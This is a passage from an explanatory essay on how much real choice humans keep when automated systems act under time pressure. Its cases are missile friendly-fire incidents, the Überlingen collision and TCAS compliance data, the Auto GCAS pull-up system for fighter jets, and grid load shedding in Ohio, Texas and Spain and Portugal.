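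The captain decided to fire, and investigators concluded that this was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team had been unable to help him regain it. Both findings can be true, but they place responsibility differently. Somebody in the strike group presumably knew where the carrier's jets were, but a captain can use only the information that reaches him in time. The investigators also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting.

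Stopping the engagement was no easier. One of the aircrew radioed, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute. To prevent the second launch, someone would have had to understand the mistake, reach the right person and be believed in less time than that.

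The Vincennes fired in 1988 although its data were correct, and a clearer display of altitude might have helped. The Gettysburg fired in 2024 on data that were partly wrong. It would have been more useful there to show the crew that IFF had stopped working, so that they did not read a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. TWZ reports that the Navy found the IFF software problem on other types of ship and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts more weight on people, citing too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge the error strongly enough. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

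According to the published findings, the captain decided to engage, so a requirement for human consent would have changed nothing. The findings include no claim that a doctrine statement launched either missile.

### The F-15s over Kuwait

Less is known about the loss of three American F-15E jets over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake, and Kuwait accepted responsibility. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported a general belief that a Patriot battery was to blame and linked the incident to the dangers of AI. But according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles.

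Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not confirm the Journal's account. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that in September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire. That establishes which side fired, but not why. If the Journal's sources are right, a person in a cockpit made the mistake. The incident is evidence against automated air defence only if an investigation shows that an automated system was involved.

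### More operators, the same errors

The Army tried to give people more control over Patriot after 2003. In 2006 it tested new software and a coordination centre that would move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team with a better view of the airspace. Hawley, whose group monitored the test, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected level of skill. Ten years later he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced a situation nobody had prepared them for.

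Putting a person back in control of firing therefore did not by itself give that person a real choice. US policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined it and that in practice it can mean little more than having somebody at the console. In his view, a badly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever mode it is set to.

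According to Bode and Watts, operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output and abort an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado could abort the attack but met none of the other conditions. The director who readied the launchers on 2 April had forgotten or never learned how the system would respond, and the Gettysburg's captain did not know what was in the air.

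An Iranian case that Bode and Watts examine shows that authority is of little use without time and communications. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. The crew had heard repeated warnings of cruise missiles. An Iranian commander said the operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. The system could also fire automatically, and which mode it was in that night is uncertain. Bode and Watts think it was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them.

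Bode and Watts conclude that control at the moment of firing matters more than control during earlier stages such as design. The Tornado case suggests the opposite. The Patriot crew had a minute to exercise control, but others had already set the criteria and rules, left the codes missing, and routed the aircraft past the battery. The operators could have met Bode and Watts' conditions only if those people had done their work differently.

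Some of the most useful remedies applied to the aircraft rather than the battery. Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a check with a control authority after each take-off. If the Tornado's crew had been warned while over Iraq, they would have had far more than a minute to respond.

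## Collision avoidance in airliners and fighter jets

Two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute before they meet, about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works out a response for the crews and instructs them to climb or descend, and international rules require them to obey. Some American fighter jets carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls itself and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground, although the pilot can override it.

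TCAS is formally a consent system, because the aircraft keeps to its path until a pilot changes it, while Auto GCAS gives the pilot only a veto. This difference does not settle which pilot keeps more of the decision, because timing also matters. An airline pilot has to act within seconds of hearing the TCAS instruction. Auto GCAS does not intervene until the fighter pilot has almost no time left to avoid the crash alone.

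### How TCAS chooses a direction

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and the replies show their distance and height. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left until the aircraft are closest. When this time gets short, the crew hears "traffic, traffic", a warning to look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb", which pilots call a resolution advisory, and a green band on an instrument marks the vertical speed to aim for. At cruising height, the resolution advisory comes about 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

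TCAS chooses the direction by comparing how much vertical distance a climb and a descent would each produce. The target gap is 300 to 700 feet, according to the American regulator, the FAA. If both directions would achieve this, TCAS picks the one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange their choices by data link, without the crews' involvement, so that one aircraft passes above and the other below. If both units pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number switches.

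TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the situation gets worse and TCAS calls for a faster climb or descent. If the first instruction comes 36 seconds before the collision and the pilot takes five seconds to react, a level airliner needs about three more seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. It climbs or descends about 40 feet while reaching that rate and 700 feet in the remaining 28 seconds, for a total of about 740 feet.

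That is barely more than the largest vertical gap TCAS is designed to achieve, and each extra second of thought reduces it by 25 feet. If the other aircraft does not respond, the crew may have less than two seconds to spare. Five seconds is enough for a trained pilot to react, but hardly enough to judge whether the instruction is right. The designers allotted almost all the available time to carrying out the instruction.

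### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their paths crossed near Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders and TCAS data.

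The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also handling a delayed arrival at another workstation and trying to reach an airport through a faulty telephone system. The visual alarm that should have alerted him to the conflict was out of service. He ordered one aircraft to descend at least a minute too late to keep the two the required distance apart.

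| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins ordering a descent | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
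| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's pilots had just begun to descend on the controller's order when TCAS told them to climb. They noticed the conflict within three seconds, whereas the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment on consent often missed conflicts. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the instruction to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls briefly eased the descent. The controller, who had received no answer to his first order, then repeated it. The captain acknowledged the repeated order, and the aircraft descended faster.

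The Boeing's pilots began descending within about two seconds of the instruction, as they had practised in a simulator. The radio channel was busy, so they could not report this to the controller until 13 seconds before the collision. He therefore did not know, when he repeated his order, that TCAS was sending the Boeing down too. The planes descended at almost the same rate until they collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

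### Why both crews need the same rule

The two crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The controller had given the Boeing no new order, so if both crews had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Even if the Tupolev's crew had ignored both TCAS and the controller and stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet beneath them.

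Each crew followed an instruction that would have been safe if the other aircraft had flown as expected. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, who expected the Boeing to stay level, and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, which had instructed the Tupolev to climb. Pilots therefore can't weigh a TCAS instruction against the controller's, because another crew may already be following the matching TCAS instruction.

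There are good reasons for a shared rule that pilots follow TCAS. It reassesses the danger every second, whereas the controller's first order at Überlingen took almost eight seconds to speak. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft directly, while the controller learns of its instructions only when a pilot reports them. The controller may also have already made a mistake by the time TCAS intervenes. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

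The rules in force in 2002 were less clear. The procedures of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Another ICAO document said that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's operating manual also prohibited such manoeuvres, but it described keeping a lookout and obeying the controller as the most important ways of preventing collisions, and it listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

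The Tupolev's crew therefore had the authority to choose but little basis for choosing. They could see the Boeing's lights, but the BFU found that nobody could reliably judge its height or path against a dark sky. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator, and they had 36 seconds to settle a question that the rules had left open.

Controllers' instructions had conflicted with TCAS elsewhere too. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a Boeing 737 and a smaller ATR 72 approaching each other at 7,000 feet. A controller who was busy with other traffic told the 737 to descend when the aircraft were less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS told the ATR to descend. Its pilot obeyed and immediately told the controller, which the crew of the Boeing in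 the Überlingen collision could not do in time.

Current guidance removes the ambiguity by requiring pilots to follow the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. Pilots must also notify the controller of any TCAS instruction that takes them off their assigned path. Once a pilot has reported such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. ICAO had already published this rule for controllers before the accident, but it only helps if the pilot's report reaches the controller.

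Engineers also changed the software. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried version 7.0 of TCAS, which could reverse a climb or descent instruction that was not working, but not while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists this flaw as a factor at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. An early enough reversal could have sent the Boeing up while the Tupolev continued down.

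Version 7.1 has better reversal logic and a clearer spoken instruction. According to the FAA, it replaces "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", to make it clearer that the pilot must reduce the rate of climb or descent. European rules now require this version. The new logic gives some protection if a crew does not obey. Radar records suggest this protection is still necessary.

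### How often pilots follow the instructions

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, studied 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. An aircraft's transponder can send a copy of each TCAS instruction to radar stations on the ground, so the researchers could compare the instructions with what the aircraft did next. They analysed 1,176 first instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess 144 of these, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds.

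The stricter of the researchers' two methods checked whether an aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of the instructions correctly and responded too weakly to 24%. The researchers classified 34% of the responses as going in the opposite direction and 5% as excessive. Organisations representing pilots and controllers reacted with alarm. For example, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reports that 34% of aircraft "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction".

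Most of the responses counted as opposite were to instructions to level off, which makes the result less alarming. A typical aircraft in this group was climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when the instruction came. If the pilot took five seconds to react and then slowed the climb as gently as the design assumes, levelling off would take more than nine seconds in total. A pilot who responded exactly as the designers intended could therefore still be climbing at the eight-second check and be counted as disobeying.

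The second method allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's initial speed. Under this method, 55% of responses were correct, 31% were weak, 4% were excessive and 1% were opposite, with no response in the remaining 9% of cases. Very few pilots went the wrong way, but nearly half did not respond as the design requires.

Pilots complied least with TCAS instructions to climb or descend. Even by the second method, they correctly followed only 30% of climb instructions and 34% of descend instructions, compared with more than 60% of instructions to level off. Almost a quarter of the climb and descend instructions produced no detectable response after eight seconds. Of 22 aircraft whose pilots had ignored a climb instruction still in force after 12 seconds, 20 had not reacted and the other two had moved the wrong way, so these pilots were not merely slow.

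Airline pilots responded correctly most often (59%) and business jet pilots least often (40%). Differences between countries of registration were small. A few aircraft were flying with TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without instructions, which leaves the other aircraft to resolve the conflict alone.

The radar data cannot show why pilots fail to comply, but unnecessary alerts may be one reason. An airliner climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude can trigger an instruction because another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet above that altitude. TCAS does not account for the pilots' plan to level off. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often wait until they reach the assigned altitude before responding. In the United States, some aviation organisations have asked for fewer alerts of this kind, which prompted Olszta and Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory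 to examine 36,689 TCAS instructions.

Pilots who often hear unnecessary instructions to level off may become slower to respond to an urgent one to climb. How much danger this causes is less clear. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL considered its study poorly suited to directly showing whether disobedience reduces safety. Among close encounters, aircraft that followed a descend instruction passed an average of 407 feet from the other aircraft (four cases), compared with 295 feet when the response was too weak (12 cases) and 60 feet when it was in the opposite direction (two cases). This pattern is expected, but the samples are small.

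### Autopilots that fly the instruction

One remedy is to have the autopilot follow TCAS instructions. Airbus introduced a mode that does this, beginning with the A380 around 2009. If the autopilot is on when an instruction comes, it starts the climb or descent, and the pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. On other aircraft, IATA's guidance to disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand still makes sense. IATA also advises pilots to follow their airline's procedures where these differ.

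In the autopilot mode, the aircraft follows the instruction unless the pilot vetoes it. In an older aircraft, a surprised pilot who does nothing disobeys the instruction. This change of default could matter a great deal, since almost a quarter of climb and descend instructions in the European study had produced no response after eight seconds. Pilots lose little discretion, because the rules already oblige them to obey, and they can still intervene if the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft.

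The autopilot would also follow unnecessary instructions, but the most common of these only makes an aircraft level off a little early. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, should issue fewer of them. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand, but for ACAS X they built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including pilots who respond late. They assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and changes of instruction, and a computer worked out the best action for each situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the action in the resulting tables.

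Like TCAS, ACAS X issues instructions to climb, descend or level off. But its rule author must also decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept for each collision prevented. This is the same comparison between F and M, and engineers have to make it explicitly before takeoff.

### Auto GCAS and the last possible moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground when they are concentrating on a target, lose track of which way is up, or black out in a hard turn. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such accidents with US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. These accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (DVIDS, 2024). Neither a spoken warning nor a system that waits for consent would help an unconscious pilot.

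Auto GCAS stores a digital map of ground heights and continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre immediately. The manoeuvre is usually to roll the wings level and pull up at about 5 g. The pilot can fly freely as long as this path clears the ground by a safety margin. When the margin is about to disappear, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

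An invented example shows how late this can be. A jet is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards, after allowing for gravity. The height it loses while pulling out is roughly

speed² / (4g) × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

The jet also needs 125 metres for a second spent rolling level and 50 metres as a safety margin, so the system has to act at a height of about 390 metres, about three seconds before the jet would otherwise hit the ground. If the system had to warn the pilot and allow five seconds for a response, as TCAS does, it would need to sound the alarm 625 metres higher, at about 1,015 metres.

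A fighter pilot on a training attack might deliberately dive well below 1,015 metres. An alarm at that height would interrupt the exercise, and an automatic pull-up would ruin it. Waiting until 390 metres avoids most of these interruptions and gives the system better evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the pilot has blacked out in one of 10,000 such dives. At 1,015 metres, the system may be unable to tell the 10,000 jets apart, so acting then would interrupt 9,999 conscious pilots to save one who is unconscious. By 390 metres, nearly all the conscious pilots will have started to pull up. If only one of them is late, the system will activate twice, and one of those activations will be a save.

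Waiting raises p, the probability that the alarm is true, from one in 10,000 to one in two. It does almost no harm as long as the escape manoeuvre will still work. Dekker and Woods' air traffic controllers were in a worse position, because intervening became harder the longer they waited. Auto GCAS can wait because its computer can calculate quite precisely how long the manoeuvre will take.

### Doing no harm before saving the jet

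The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* lists "Do No Harm" as the designers' first priority, which means that the system must not make flying more dangerous. For example, it switches itself off if it cannot verify the orientation sensors' readings, because it might otherwise pull the jet towards the ground. The escape manoeuvre must also not injure the pilot, overstress the airframe or send the jet out of control.

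The next priority is to stay out of the pilot's way. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This makes sense if pilots can switch the system off or persuade the Air Force not to buy it, because it can't prevent crashes if it is off or was never installed. Winning pilots over was a concern. Air Force Materiel Command quotes General Hoffman describing the programme as a lesson in getting "perhaps an unwilling customer" to embrace technology that works.

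The results so far support the designers. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 F-16s and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of this type of accident. In some of the saves, there is little doubt that the pilot would not have recovered alone. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a cockpit video of what was then the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot had passed out.

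The system has since been added to the F-35. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the office in charge of that jet expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. These figures come from organisations that developed or manage the system. AFRL does not publish a count of unwanted activations alongside its saves, so outsiders cannot check how often the system interferes with pilots.

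### The choice that waiting preserves

The ability to override in the last three seconds gives the pilot little control by itself, because a pilot who feels the stick move has no time to compare the terrain map with other evidence. If the automatic manoeuvre is correct, overriding it for long would be fatal. The override is mainly useful when the pilot already has information the computer lacks, such as that the map is wrong or that pulling up would lead into another jet.

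Pilots have their real choice before the system acts. In the example, a conscious pilot can use the 625 metres between the two trigger heights to continue the attack, turn away or pull up at any point. They can see the ground and know what they intended to do. An earlier intervention would take these options away even with a more generous override, because the pilot would have to keep cancelling it to fly a normal mission. An unconscious pilot has no choice whether the system intervenes early or late.

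Because the system acts late, its safety margin is small, and a map error or a slow roll could use it up. A disoriented pilot might also override a correct manoeuvre because it feels wrong. Pilots who trust the system may start to fly closer to the ground, which would be especially dangerous if it had switched itself off and they had not noticed, much as the Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF had failed. The cockpit therefore needs to show clearly when the protection is off.

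An airliner cannot wait as long as a fighter before it starts to avoid a collision. Its passengers and airframe cannot take a 5 g pull-up, so it needs nearly half a minute to build up a safe vertical gap. TCAS also has to predict the path of another aircraft, which may turn, climb or ignore its instructions, whereas the fighter's system has to avoid only the ground, which is fixed and mapped. TCAS therefore has to act while its prediction is still uncertain, and some of its alarms will seem unnecessary.

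Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed a system that automatically steers fighters away from other aircraft, and have combined it with Auto GCAS. As at Überlingen, each jet's manoeuvre is safe only if it is compatible with the other's. When both manoeuvres are automatic, a pilot's hesitation no longer makes them incompatible, though a pilot who overrides the system still can.

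## Automatic and manual load shedding on power grids

When demand for electricity exceeds what power stations can supply, grid operators deliberately disconnect some customers, because otherwise everyone may lose power. The industry calls this *load shedding*, where "load" means demand. An operator in a control room can order the cuts by hand, or relays can make them automatically under a standing rule. Unlike a fighter pilot, who can override an automatic pull-up, a household cannot override a relay that cuts off its electricity.

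### Frequency, voltage and the relays

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations must generate what customers use from one moment to the next. Any shortfall shows in the grid's *frequency*, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second. This is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, and conventional generators spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the motion of these heavy machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid.

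How fast it falls at first depends on how much energy the spinning machines hold:

initial fall per second = normal frequency × shortfall / (2 × stored energy)

During the Texas emergency of February 2021, the spinning machines on the grid stored roughly 300 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. The Texas grid keeps about 2.3 gigawatts in reserve against sudden losses. Losing that much generation at once would lower the frequency by 60 × 2.3 / 600, or 0.23 Hz per second, where 600 is twice the stored energy. If nothing responded, the frequency would drop from 60 to 59.3 Hz in three seconds, too fast for any control room to act. Other generators normally stop the fall by raising their output within seconds, but only if they have spare capacity.

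If grid frequency falls too low, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers in steps. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021), an inquiry by the US energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards, gives the settings for Texas. The relays must disconnect at least 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, at least 15% in total at 58.9 Hz, and at least 25% in total at 58.5 Hz. They typically take half a second to act.

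Power stations also have relays, which disconnect generators before low frequency damages them. Texas rules require these relays to delay disconnection so that the grid has time to recover. A generator must stay connected for at least nine minutes once the frequency falls to 59.4 Hz, but for only 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, and at 57.5 Hz it may disconnect immediately.

*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires. Unlike frequency, it varies from place to place. It depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it, including most motors, lowers it. A transmission line raises the voltage when it carries little current and lowers it when it carries a lot.

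### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Low voltage and overloaded lines can bring down a grid even when its frequency is normal. Northern Ohio belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, and on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 that grid had enough generation to keep its frequency steady. Nothing therefore triggered the relays that respond to low frequency.

FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, lost three high-voltage lines between 3:05 and 3:41 pm when they sagged into trees. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines and lowered the voltage further. Just before 4:06 pm another line, Sammis–Star, disconnected under the strain. The failure spread far beyond Ohio within minutes, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

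FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers by hand, but did not use it. The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout estimated in its 2004 final report that cutting 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the wider collapse. The blackout eventually cut off some 61,800 MW of demand.

The operators had 24 minutes between the loss of the third line and the loss of Sammis–Star, a long time by the standards of missile crews and pilots. But their alarm software had failed shortly after 2:14 pm without their realising it. Neighbouring control rooms and a nuclear power station telephoned to report trouble, which gave the operators some independent evidence, but time ran out before they had used it to detect the problem.

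Fear of blame can also make operators reluctant to use their authority. If an operator blacks out part of Cleveland and so prevents a larger blackout, the only visible result is angry customers. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. This is sensible, but it would probably not have been enough in 2003, because the operators did not know they needed to shed load. Relays that responded to low voltage could have cut load without anyone in the control room understanding the danger.

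### Texas, 15 February 2021

The operators in Texas did understand it. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, was facing record winter demand on the night of 14 February 2021 while power stations were freezing. Between about 10 pm and 1 am, breakdowns removed some 6,000 MW of generation. ERCOT's operators first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. When reserves fell below 1,430 MW, the threshold for the highest level of emergency, they began to order compulsory cuts. FERC and NERC reconstruct the next 42 minutes:

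| Time (am) | Frequency | What happened | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | Operators order the first cut | 1,000 MW |
| 1:26 | 60.001 Hz | Frequency recovers | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | Operators order a second cut as more generators fail | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | Operators order a third cut | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | Generators' nine-minute delay begins | 5,000 MW |
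| 1:54 | 59.304 Hz | Frequency reaches its lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | Operators order a fourth cut; frequency then climbs above 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising | Operators order a fifth cut | 10,500 MW |
| 2:02 | Above 60 Hz | Frequency returns to normal | 10,500 MW |

The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was running. The three automatic load-shedding stages together were meant to cut about 15,400 MW of demand at that point, so they might not have made up for the loss. FERC and NERC think the whole ERCOT grid could have lost power.

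The automatic stages helped very little before then. At its lowest, the frequency was 0.004 Hz above the first stage's setting, close enough to trip some relays, but these disconnected only about 276 MW of load. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the rules allowed generators to disconnect after nine minutes but did not require any automatic disconnection of customers to prevent this. The grid therefore depended on people to shed load in that range, because a steady frequency of 59.35 Hz could have blacked out Texas before any automatic stage was due to act.

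If the frequency in Texas had fallen slightly further, the first stage of automatic load shedding would have cut about 3,100 MW within half a second, as much as the operators ordered at 1:50. This would not necessarily have made the grid safer, because it would have come on top of the cuts already under way. FERC and NERC warn that the frequency might have risen above 60 Hz, or the voltage might have risen too high in some areas, causing more generators to disconnect. They say that only a detailed simulation could show what would have happened.

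The operators' orders cut demand much more slowly than the relays did. By 2:02, the operators had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW, but demand had fallen only about 6,000 MW since their first order. The reduction did not reach about 9,500 MW until 2:09. The order at 1:50, before the nine-minute delay began, probably did more to end the danger than the one at 1:55, which had little time to take effect before the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz. An operator who waited for the delay to begin would have had much less than nine minutes to think.

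Ordering a larger cut at 1:26 would have been hard to justify. The frequency had just recovered, and cutting more power would have left more homes without heating on a freezing night to prevent something that might not happen. The air traffic controllers Dekker and Woods describe faced the same difficulty. Within the next 25 minutes, Texas lost more than 3,200 MW of generation, and the case for a large cut became obvious.

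ERCOT's operators nevertheless had more real choice than many of the people in earlier cases. They had the authority to order cuts and could choose their size. They also had good evidence, because frequency can be measured directly and shows whether a cut is working. They had little time, but they used most of it well.

### Whose power goes off

ERCOT's operators decided how much demand to cut and when. Transmission and distribution companies choose which customers lose power, using plans they draw up beforehand. Texas classes customers such as hospitals, police and fire stations, water works and homes with life-sustaining equipment as critical. The companies protect some circuits from both manual and automatic cuts because they serve critical customers. A house on the same circuit as a hospital may therefore keep its heating while a house across the road, on another circuit, loses it.

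For the automatic stages, Texas requires companies to spread the disconnected customers across the region, regardless of their retailer. Other regions distribute the disconnections differently. In MISO's area, which stretches from Canada to Louisiana, several small municipal utilities have to disconnect all their customers in one step.

An exemption from load shedding protects only the sites that the utility knows are critical. Gas facilities in Texas had to apply to their utility for critical status, and most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed did not have it. When the utilities followed ERCOT's orders to shed load, they cut off some of the sites that supplied gas to power stations. This contributed to the fuel shortage, though nobody knows by how much, because the weather was also cutting off gas sites. An inquiry into a similar cold spell in 2011 had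 already recommended that grid companies review which gas facilities were critical.

In a long emergency, exempting some circuits also makes it harder to share the cuts fairly. Companies are supposed to rotate the cuts so that nobody goes without power for long. By the evening of 15 February, ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, up to 28% of demand. Another 25% had to stay connected so that the automatic stages would have something to cut. If critical circuits made up a further 25% (an invented figure), the companies could rotate the cuts only among the remaining half of demand. Each customer in that half would be without power 56% of the time.

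Companies were largely unable to rotate the outages. They had planned for much smaller cuts, and ERCOT had cancelled its load-shedding drills for that winter because of the pandemic. Some companies cut circuits they had set aside for the automatic relays. This spread the outages a little more widely but reduced protection against a sudden loss of generation, since a relay cannot cut off a customer who already has no power.

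More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days, though storm damage caused some of the outages. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Operators could not have compared the needs of households on different circuits at 1:50 in the morning. Only the people who wrote the lists, months earlier, had time to weigh and debate those needs.

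Texas changed the law that June, setting up a committee to map the facilities the electricity supply depends on and requiring regulators to write rules for giving gas facilities critical status. Only sites that have prepared for severe weather can qualify, so companies cannot use the status as a substitute for insulation. Utilities must also tell households about involuntary cuts and how to apply for protection, though each new exemption leaves fewer customers to share the next cut.

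### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Cutting demand was the right response in Texas because the grid was short of generation. Relays in Spain and Portugal also cut off customers in response to an apparent shortage, but power stations there were disconnecting because the voltage was too high. The collapse left about 55 million people without electricity, and restoring supply took around 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to a summary of the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026), it was the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

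The Spanish operators had spent the half hour before the blackout dealing with a different problem. Power flows began to oscillate at 12:03 pm and again at 12:19. To damp the oscillations, the operators connected more transmission lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These measures worked, but they also raised the voltage, partly because the lines were now carrying less current, though it was still within the permitted range.

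Generators began to disconnect at 12:32:57, when the grid lost 355 MW in Granada. It lost another 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose. The higher voltage then triggered other plants' own protection, which switched them off.

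Spain's voltage limits left little room for error. The upper limit for normal operation was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. But Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could already disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. ENTSO-E also found that many plants' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Each plant carried out a pre-authorised response that made sense for its own equipment, and together these responses brought down the grid.

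The loss of so much generation made the frequency fall, and at 12:33:19 relays in Spain and Portugal began cutting off customers. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Power Magazine reports that a direct-current line to France kept transmitting constant power until it failed at 12:33:24.

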